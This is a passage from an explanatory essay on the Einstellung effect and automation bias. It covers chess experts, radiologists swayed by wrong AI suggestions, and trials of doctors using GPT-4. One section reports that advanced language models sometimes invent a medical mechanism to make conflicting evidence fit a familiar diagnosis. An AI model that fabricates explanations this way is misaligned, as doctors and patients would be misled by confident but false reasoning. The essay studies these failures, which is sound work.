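The experiment is in some ways less conclusive than the smothered-mate studies. It had no version of the position without the familiar move, so nobody knows how many of the eight experts would have found the best move without it. The third condition is therefore not met. Only one position had a good familiar move, and that position may also have differed from the others in difficulty. It always came before the three positions where the familiar move was a blunder, so players might have learned to distrust a tempting mate in the corner by the time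 they reached those three.

In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar rook move leads to a forced loss, according to a footnote in their paper. Yet the experts did worst on this position. Only 75 per cent of International and Grand Masters and 67 per cent of Masters found the best move. The paper gives 13 per cent for the 12 Candidate Masters, which must be slightly wrong because no whole number of players out of 12 comes to that, but few of them can have succeeded.

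These results are compatible if the effect depends on how good the familiar move looks to the player. Sheridan and Reingold's experts could see that the blunders were bad. The rook move presumably looked strong to many of the players who missed the best move, because the loss became clear only several moves later.

An expert who would reject a bad answer and keep looking can therefore stop at an acceptable one and miss a better one. Suppose that a tax adviser's software proposes an arrangement that would save a client £2,000. She checks that it is legal and that the sums are right, and she has no reason to suspect that another arrangement would save £6,000. If the software had proposed something plainly illegal, she would have gone back to the client's accounts and might have found the better arrangement. A proposal that broke an obscure tax rule could mislead her just as easily, because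 it would pass the same checks. The chess experiments did not test suggestions from a machine, so this is only a prediction.

### Does expertise make people rigid?

Some psychologists have argued that experts are especially prone to this kind of failure. Robert Sternberg, for instance, listed "increased rigidity" among the drawbacks of expertise. This is plausible because experts have more practised solutions that could stop them from noticing a better one.

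In *Expertise as Mental Set*, Wiley (1998) tested the Einstellung effect with people who knew a lot or a little about baseball. They took a word-association test, in which people see three words and have to think of a fourth that goes with all of them. For example, "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People who knew more about baseball did worse on items where baseball knowledge suggested a wrong answer.

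Other studies also suggest that experience can be a hindrance. When Frensch and Sternberg (1989) changed the rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, although they still played better overall. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. A more controlled replication by Vasta and colleagues (1997) found the opposite, so Hecht and Proffitt's result may not be reliable.

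Bilalić and colleagues reply that these studies tested experts outside their expertise. Knowing baseball gives someone no special ability at word associations, and nobody is yet an expert at bridge with new rules. A fair test would give experts an unusual problem in their own field, as the chess experiments do.

The reply convincingly defends experts doing their usual work, but it does not undo Wiley's result that knowledge can block an answer even when the person has no reason to use that knowledge. Experts also sometimes have to work outside their usual conditions. A radiologist who starts using a new program still knows just as much about X-rays, but deciding when to trust the program may be as unfamiliar as playing bridge with new rules.

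Stronger chess players clearly missed the better solution less often. All six Grand Masters found the short mate, and none of the Candidate Masters did. Knowing less did not help players weaker than the Candidate Masters. The researchers showed the critical version to a number of them, and none found the short mate.

In the second experiment, stronger players were more likely to avoid the trap by seeing the best move at once, and more likely to find it later if they had not. International and Grand Masters saw it at once in half of the cases, compared with 9 per cent for Candidate Masters. Bilalić and colleagues then examined the cases in which players had not seen it at once, leaving out the position in which nobody did. International and Grand Masters went on to find the move in 11 of 12 of these cases, Masters in 13 of 24, and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

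Eye-tracking research suggests how skill could help in the first way. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which experts looked at the pieces that mattered to the best move more than intermediate players did. This difference appeared within the first five places their eyes stopped. But noticing relevant pieces quickly can also mislead experts. In Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, experts took an average of 0.4 seconds to first look at the corner with the tempting mate, while novices took 0.7 seconds.

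It is less clear that the familiar move impairs stronger players less. Bilalić and colleagues found that it lowered performance by about three standard deviations at every skill level they could compare. International Masters fell to about the level of Class A players, and Masters fell to about the level of Class B players. The stronger players still did better than the weaker ones because they had more skill to begin with.

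The Grand Masters' perfect score does not settle this. A drop of three standard deviations would put them at a level between Class A players, 63 per cent of whom found the short mate on the extinction board, and Candidate Masters, all of whom found it, so six successes out of six would not be very surprising. In the researchers' own statistical model, a typical Grand Master also has only a 64 per cent chance of finding the short mate when the smothered mate is there too. Some of the Grand Masters might well have missed the short mate in a harder position.

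In the easiest position of the second experiment, none of the Candidate Masters showed the Einstellung effect, but more than half of the Class C players did, although all of them solved the position when the familiar move was gone. Whether a person shows the effect therefore depends on how hard the better solution is for that person, and a study that uses the same problems for everyone will tend to make the best players look immune.

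In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tried to reduce differences in knowledge by recruiting 12 players who specialised in the same line of play. In the first position, a well-known pawn advance was the right plan. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed. All the players solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a white knight had also moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, but none of the other seven players did.

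This failure differs from the one with the smothered mate because most of the players thought of the right plan. They then dismissed it, apparently because they had just learned that the bishop's position ruled it out. The best players were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back and examined the plan properly. They may have done this because they were more flexible or because they were better at judging how poor the alternatives were. Bilalić and colleagues accept that knowledge played a part, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

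In their 2014 article, Bilalić and colleagues suggest that greater expertise also makes people more immune to cognitive bias in science and medicine. The chess results support this only indirectly. A chess player who overlooks a strong reply usually finds out within minutes, when the opponent plays it. A doctor who settles on an adequate treatment may never find out that a better one existed, and so has less chance to learn from the mistake.

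*Inflexibility of Experts* also compares chess players with firefighters. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) found that experienced bush firefighters reversed their forecasts of a fire's spread when the same problem was presented in a different setting. One senior expert solved the problem that had confused the others. Bilalić and colleagues liken this expert to their strongest chess players, but one firefighter is not enough evidence that seniority protects people in general.

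## Radiologists shown a wrong answer by a machine

Radiologists who read images with an automated tool can be misled by the tool's answer, whereas the chess players were misled by a pattern they already knew. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a wrong answer from a tool affects radiologists reading mammograms, or breast X-rays.

### The mammography experiment

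Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean the breast looks normal or has a harmless finding, categories 4 and 5 mean the radiologist suspects cancer, and category 3 falls in between. Doctors use the category to help decide what care the woman needs next.

Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The product did not exist, so the researchers could choose which suggestions were wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

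| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

All three groups disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not just copying them. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than inexperienced ones. The very experienced were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

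Experience gave clearer protection against suggestions that were too high. The researchers' measure of how far these suggestions swayed readers averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. A category that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. This comparison does not show that experience protects equally well against a category that is too low, which can delay cancer treatment.

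These figures are a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice and did not test a working product. The suggestions were also wrong for 30 per cent of the test mammograms, and a tool that made so many mistakes might soon lose its users' trust.

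The experiment meets at most two of the four conditions for the Einstellung effect. The machine's answer probably came first, although a radiologist could have looked at the image before reading the suggestion. A better answer was available, since each mammogram had a correct category. The third condition is not met. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. The fourth condition is not met either, because nobody recorded where the radiologists looked. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that the team planned to use eye-tracking next.

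### Missing a second abnormality

Radiologists can also miss things because of something they have found themselves. In the 1960s, researchers noticed that radiologists who had spotted one abnormality in an image often missed another. They called this "satisfaction of search", because they thought radiologists felt satisfied after the first finding and stopped looking.

According to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, about 30 years passed before anyone tested the explanation that radiologists stop searching once they find an abnormality. Berbaum and colleagues then timed radiologists reading chest X-rays with one abnormality or several. If the radiologists stopped at the first abnormality, they should have finished sooner on X-rays with several, because they should have found one sooner. They spent the same amount of time on both kinds of X-ray.

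Later tests gave mixed results. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of early stopping when people looked for faint, semi-transparent faces in photographs of natural scenes. Early stopping can therefore cause such misses, but a radiologist who must report on the whole chest may search differently.

Berbaum's result is closer to what happened in chess, where players kept searching after they had found the smothered mate. But the smothered mate and the short mate are competing answers to one question, whereas a radiologist who finds a lung nodule has no reason to reject a broken rib, since both belong in the report.

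Eye-tracking also suggests that radiologists do look at many of the abnormalities they miss. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30 per cent of errors, the radiologist never looked directly at the nodule. In another 25 per cent, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist had not recognised it. In the remaining 45 per cent, the radiologist looked for longer but still made the wrong decision.

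The chess players who spent little time looking at the squares of the short mate most resemble the radiologists who never looked at the nodule. Researchers could also use eye tracking to find out how a wrong AI answer misleads radiologists. If the answer blocks their search, more of the abnormalities they miss should be ones they never looked at. If they trust the AI over their own judgement, more should be ones they examined and then dismissed.

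### Eye movements with an AI display

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, came closer to testing this. They tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then six weeks later interpreted the same cases with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions and scores them out of 100. The tool's mistakes were real, although the researchers deliberately chose many cases that it got wrong.

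The tool had missed 14 cancers, and the readers' median detection rate for these fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. The readers did better with the tool on 14 healthy cases where it had raised a false alarm, clearing 39 per cent of them, up from 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did so when the tool displayed three false marks with scores of 10 to 35.

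Both changes could have occurred because the readers flagged fewer cases in the second round. Low scores may have reassured them, or they may have been less inclined to call women back for some unrelated reason. The reading with AI always came second, so the results cannot separate these possibilities. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would help distinguish them.

This study comes closer than Dratsch's to meeting the third condition, because the same readers had found most of the missed cancers without AI. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because the tool left these cancers unmarked, and a missing mark brings a solution to mind only if the reader takes it to mean "normal".

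The eye movements do not meet the fourth condition. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations, or pauses of the eye, per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The difference is about one fixation every half-minute, which seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Fixations also became slightly shorter in some cases, which were the false alarms according to the conference abstract and the missed cancers according to AuntMinnie. These figures show that readers looked slightly less, but not that their eyes kept returning to a wrong mark, as the chess players' eyes did to the smothered mate.

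In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate overall with AI, and RSNA reports that they spent longer looking at regions with real lesions. A wrong mark might also hold their attention and draw it away from a real lesion elsewhere, but this result doesn't show whether it does.

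### Who follows a false alarm

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, even very experienced radiologists often gave wrong answers. Experience protected readers much better in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

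The type of mistake may explain the difference. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations in the arteries that can look like an aneurysm. A specialist who has seen many of these can look at the marked spot and reject the alarm, much as Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts rejected blunders. A slightly wrong BI-RADS category is harder to dismiss because there is no single spot to check. The aneurysm study also had only three readers in each experience group, so a few unusually sceptical specialists could have produced the result.

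Radiologists can differ greatly in how they respond to a machine's errors. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes marking possible nodules. The preprint, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), reports each radiologist's results. One accepted eight of 12 false boxes, while the other two accepted one each. Another 12 X-rays had a nodule but no box. The first radiologist got eight of these right without the display and two with it. The other two did slightly better with the display.

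### Other reasons to follow a wrong answer

The first section listed trust and saved effort among the causes of automation bias. Fear of blame and anchoring could also make a radiologist give the machine's answer. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the reader gives the machine's answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Einstellung effect | It keeps other answers from coming to mind | Readers who judge the image first are much less likely to give it |
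| Rational deference | The tool seems more likely to be right | Readers may give up a correct answer of their own, especially if the tool has a good record |
| Saved effort | Checking takes work | Readers look less and finish sooner, especially when busy |
| Fear of blame | Overruling a tool that proves right is hard to defend | Readers follow alarms more than all-clears |
| Anchoring | The suggestion pulls their rating towards it | Ratings often move only part of the way |

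An experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues bears on the first two predictions. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had secretly moved 30 per cent of the recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists sometimes saw the recommendation before making their own decision and sometimes after an initial reading.

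When radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed its wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent). When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 per cent). A blocked search cannot explain these changes, because the radiologists had already found the better solution. If blocked searches had caused most of the errors when the AI came first, an initial reading should have prevented many of them, but the two rates were almost the same.

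Deference therefore explains these results better than the Einstellung effect. However, the experiment had only six readers and used recommendations that were wrong by just one category. A larger mistake, or one that drew attention to the wrong part of the breast, might have affected the search more. The researchers call the second type of error "anchoring-related", although the radiologists' own answer came first and the later one pulled them away from it.

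It also seems to matter who gives the first answer. In many screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI rather than a human. If a first answer influenced readers only by directing their attention, its source should not affect how hard it is to dismiss. The second readers may have trusted a colleague more, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that people simply believe whatever a machine tells them.

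Following a tool can be reasonable even when it leads to errors. In Dratsch's experiment, someone who copied all 40 test suggestions would have graded 70 per cent of the mammograms correctly. If the percentages in the first table apply to those 40, the inexperienced readers got about 62 per cent right, the moderately experienced 64 per cent and the very experienced 71 per cent. The first two groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, though they could not have known this. These scores also count a missed cancer and a slightly cautious grade as equal errors.

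The radiologist who accepted most of the false boxes in the chest X-ray study also benefited from following the boxes. On the 96 X-rays where a box correctly marked the nodule, this radiologist got 16 more right with the boxes than without them, but six fewer on the 12 where the nodule had no box.

Less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often in the Dratsch, Pesapane and aneurysm experiments. Rational deference predicts this, because people who know less have more reason to rely on a tool. But the Einstellung effect also predicts it, since stronger chess players were better at finding the short mate. We therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations by comparing experience levels.

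In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they gave several reasons about equally often, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. These self-reports are useful but not decisive, because the chess players sincerely misreported what they were doing.

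Evidence that readers are saving effort is weak. The readers in Taib's study looked slightly less often at the cancers that the tool had missed, but they spent longer on cases with more marks (a median of 34 seconds for four or more marks and 25 seconds for none), though those images may have been harder. In the study of 150 women, RSNA reports no evidence that AI changed reading time. A better test would give the same readers a light workload on one day and a heavy one on another.

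The evidence on fear of blame is mixed. The inexperienced readers in Dratsch's experiment were easily swayed by categories that were too high, as one would expect if they feared missing a cancer. Taib's readers did the opposite, dismissing more false alarms and missing more cancers that the tool had left unmarked. None of these experiments could harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit, so people can follow a wrong answer without that pressure. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Whether it does may depend on what they expect to have to explain. If radiologists have to explain every diagnosis, they have a reason to check the tool's answer, but if they have to explain every disagreement with the tool, they have a reason to agree with it. An experiment could compare these two rules.

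Anchoring is hard to distinguish from deference when researchers count only right and wrong answers. Suppose the correct category is 2 and the tool suggests 4. A reader who chooses 3 has moved halfway towards the suggestion, while one who chooses 4 may have accepted it completely, but both answers are wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so a reader who moved only halfway might not count. Reporting how far each rating moved would be more informative.

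### Language models with familiar wrong answers

In the experiments so far, readers could often have found the right answer without the machine. A language model, however, may suggest the same wrong answer a doctor would think of first, because it was trained on medical texts in which that answer is usually right.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that tests for the Einstellung effect. The questions resemble those on the American medical licensing examination, but each contains familiar clues that point to the wrong answer. Some include a fact that rules out the usual diagnosis. Others make treatment seem right when the test-taker should ask for more information. Others give a laboratory value near the usual cutoff for treatment,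 in a patient to whom that cutoff doesn't apply.

One question describes a patient with no brain who has familiar signs of a brain bleed, including lethargy and an abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, took the abnormal EEG as a sign of possible bleeding inside the skull. But nobody would expect a normal EEG from a patient without a brain, so the abnormal result is not evidence of a bleed. The lethargy may also be the patient's usual state, since the question doesn't say how long it has lasted. The correct answer is to find out more before starting treatment.

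The question is imperfect because bleeding can occur inside the skull but outside the brain, so the absence of a brain doesn't rule out every bleed a doctor might worry about. Someone could choose the wrong option for a sensible reason. OpenAI's o1 made a clearer mistake when asked about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. It recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

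Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50 per cent each, and o1 at 48 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested models available up to December 2024, so these scores are out of date.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions in a much larger comparison of 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The models averaged 37 per cent on mARC-QA, compared with 78 per cent on MedQA, a set of more conventional medical questions. Doing well on conventional questions therefore does not guarantee doing well on mARC-QA. The average includes many small models, so it does not show whether the best recent ones have caught up with the physicians.

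A low score on mARC-QA is not enough to establish the Einstellung effect. Kim and colleagues included only questions that most of a panel of three physicians considered reasonable for a medical graduate, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation. But they did not give the models matching versions without the misleading clues, so the third condition is not met. A model that recommends a forehead cuff may have defaulted to the familiar step of rechecking blood pressure, or it may have learned something false about cuffs. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect.

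*MedEinst* (2026), another test of medical language models, describes three patterns of failure in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B. Sometimes the reasoning omits the crucial evidence. Sometimes it includes the evidence but still settles on the most likely diagnosis without properly testing it. More advanced models such as GPT-5 may also invent a medical mechanism to make the conflicting evidence fit. Only the first pattern closely resembles the behaviour of the chess players who hardly looked at the squares of the better solution. Written reasoning is also a less direct record than eye movements, because a model may use evidence that it doesn't write down.

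### When the doctor and the tool make the same mistake

If a doctor and a language model share a familiar wrong answer, the doctor may take the model's agreement as an independent second opinion and become too confident. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the doctor and the model are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree they are right about 94 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case but are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

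The mARC-QA results give some idea of how often this might happen. Most of the five physicians chose a wrong answer on 20 of the 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent on these 20, almost the same as its 52 per cent on the whole test, and consistently got nine of them right and eight wrong. The questions that misled the physicians were therefore not especially difficult for the model, which is reassuring, but an estimate from only 20 questions is very uncertain. The physicians also took the test without seeing the model's answers.

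A doctor who suspects that the obvious diagnosis is wrong might normally ask for another test, but decide not to after seeing the model give that diagnosis with a fluent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident language could worsen automation bias, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

An ordinary comparison of doctors with and without AI could easily miss this type of failure. Both groups might give the same wrong answer, so the tool would seem harmless even if it had stopped some doctors from reconsidering. Researchers would also need a version of the case without the misleading clue, as when Bilalić and colleagues moved one bishop to remove the smothered mate.

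## Doctors who pass over a better answer from a machine

Experts can also go wrong by keeping their own answer when a machine has a better one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a language model working alone scored much higher than doctors who could consult it.

### The trial by Goh and colleagues

Fifty American doctors took part in late 2023. About half were fully qualified specialists and the rest were residents, who are still training. The researchers randomly gave 25 of the doctors GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus, along with their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other 25 had only their usual references. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six written cases and was told that quality mattered more than finishing them all.

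The cases described real patients, with the history, examination and test results available at the start. They came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The researchers avoided very rare diseases and simple cases with few plausible diagnoses. They also replaced terms that would give the answer away. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

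For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored all the parts. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the cases three times without a doctor.

| | Doctors with normal references | Doctors who also had GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
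| Median score (%) | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Range of the middle half of scores (%) | 63–84 | 66–87 | 82–97 |
| Median time per case (seconds) | 565 | 519 | Not reported |

After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with normal references, but the size of this lead is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 30).

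The scoring also gave more weight to listing evidence than to reaching the right diagnosis. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, while the findings for and against the three candidates could earn up to 12. A doctor who recognised the disease immediately but wrote down only one or two findings would lose marks, whereas a language model readily fills in every box. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from filling in the form more thoroughly. Doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct final diagnosis compared with those without it, but the confidence interval, from 0.7 to 2.8, is also consistent with no benefit.

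### Why access added so little

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists three possible explanations. The doctors may have written poor prompts, anchored on their first diagnoses, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The review also notes that the trial tested none of these.

Goh and colleagues emphasise prompting. They refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the full case, while the doctors received no training. Nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used it once or never before. Doctors who used it more than once a month scored an estimated 5 points higher with it, and the others scored half a point lower. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience helped, but a doctor who asks only about causes of a lacy rash will get a worse answer than one who pastes in the whole case.

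Doctors who commit early to a diagnosis could ask the same narrow questions. For example, a doctor might read about a man with pain in his side, think of a kidney stone, and ask GPT-4 which scan would confirm one. GPT-4 could answer that question well without either of them mentioning a leaking aorta. This would be the Einstellung effect, but someone reading the conversation might see only a badly written prompt.

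The 22 saved conversations that survive, all with GPT-4, could help separate these explanations. Researchers could count how often the model named the correct diagnosis and the doctor left it out, and how often the doctor asked about only one disease. If the model rarely gave the doctors the correct diagnosis, they cannot have rejected it often.

The doctors may also have had good reasons to doubt GPT-4. In December 2023, they could not have known that it would score 92 per cent on these cases, and language models were already known for inventing facts in fluent prose. If a doctor had no time to check a surprising suggestion, it was defensible to keep a diagnosis that fitted the test results.

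An earlier experiment looked more directly at what happens after an expert commits to an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's output along with each X-ray. The other group recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

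The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers when the AI disagreed. They agreed with the AI less often than the group that saw its output from the start, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This fits the idea that an early answer makes a better one harder to accept. But the group that saw the AI's output from the start was only marginally more accurate, because it also followed the AI's mistakes. Someone who has just recorded a decision may also keep it to avoid extra work or the discomfort of reversing it, even after seriously considering the alternative.

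### Has the gap closed?

Later trials with GPT-4 had better results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes one in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care in five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2). The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, unlike in the diagnostic trial.

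The extra time may be part of the explanation. Doctors who read a suggestion carefully and revise their plan take longer than doctors who glance at it, but two more minutes of thought might have improved their plans even without GPT-4. According to the review, the tasks, the available information and the scoring also differed between the trials.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a diagnostic trial designed in response to Goh's result. The trial used a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources and 82 or 85 per cent with the model, depending on whether they or the model answered first. The model alone scored 90 per cent, but the gap between it and the clinicians who used it was small enough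 to be due to chance.

This result suggests that many of the doctors in Goh's trial never got GPT-4's best answer. If reasonable doubt about the model had been the main obstacle, a better-organised conversation should have made less difference, because the clinicians still had little evidence of how reliable the model was. But the new design could have helped by supplying a good prompt, by showing clinicians an alternative even if they would have asked only about their first idea, or both. A trial could separate these effects by giving one group the good prompt without the comparison of the two answers.

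All three trials used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Better models could widen the gap again if doctors consult them in the same way, since doctors would have more good advice to miss. The trials also used written cases, in which someone had decided which facts to include. A doctor with a real patient may know things that nobody typed into the model, and may be right to overrule it.

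### How much weight radiologists give to a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) measured how far 227 professional radiologists moved towards a particular answer from the machine, which none of the trials above did.

The radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same X-rays with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Others gave their own estimates just before seeing the AI's. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

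The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history made them slightly more accurate.

Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Confident predictions by the AI that an abnormality was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but worsened the readings of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

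To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence. Their model uses odds, the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It also uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a given AI prediction is in patients with the abnormality than in patients without it. Leaving out random variation, the model is:

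log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

A person who combines independent evidence correctly gives each source full weight (*b* = *d* = 1). The radiologists gave their own reading almost full weight (*d* = 0.88) but heavily discounted the AI (*b* = 0.26).

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10 per cent chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI then gives a prediction that is nine times as common in patients with the abnormality as in patients without it. Assume the prediction is independent of what the radiologist has already seen.

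| | Correct weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from the radiologist's own reading | 1/9 = 0.11 | (1/9)^0.88 = 0.14 |
| Multiplied by the AI's evidence | 9 | 9^0.26 = 1.77 |
| Final odds | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Final probability | 50% | 20% |

The radiologist moves in the right direction, from 10 to 20 per cent, but should have moved to 50.

This matters if it changes whether the radiologist follows up. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed abnormality. By that weighting, it is worth following up any patient whose probability of an abnormality is above one third. A radiologist who estimates 20 per cent would therefore not follow up a patient whom the correct estimate of 50 per cent shows to be worth following up.

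Among 100 such patients, 50 have the abnormality. Following up all 100 produces 50 false alarms, a loss of 50 units, while following up none produces 50 misses, a loss of 100 units. Underweighting the prediction therefore doubles the loss in this example. It would have added no loss if both estimates had fallen on the same side of one third.

The AI sometimes made radiologists worse because they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow and judged it harmless may become more worried when the AI gives a 40 per cent probability of disease, although the AI's prediction may be based only on the same shadow. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who make only that mistake, and take their own reading at face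 value, never do worse than they would without the AI, because any decision they change, they change for the better.

This overlap could in principle justify giving the AI less weight, but the weight stayed low, at 0.25 and 0.53, in two alternative models that allowed for the overlap. Those models fitted the data less well, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that all three weights are well below 1.

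Most of the radiologists did not say that they distrusted the AI. They had seen figures on its accuracy and 50 examples of its output before they began, and only 16 per cent later called it inaccurate. Overconfidence in their own readings could better explain why they gave it little weight. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, who found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

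A person can give a tool too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong, so these results need not conflict with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The tools also differed. Dratsch's fictitious product suggested a single category, while the AI here, a research model from 2019, gave probabilities. Radiologists might respond differently to a current product with a longer record.

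Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would be more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. Because the radiologists did not combine the two well, the researchers recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They accept that training might change this.

### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

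People may also reject a good tool because they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five studies with students and other members of the public. Some participants used applications to predict how well business students would do. Others ranked American states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

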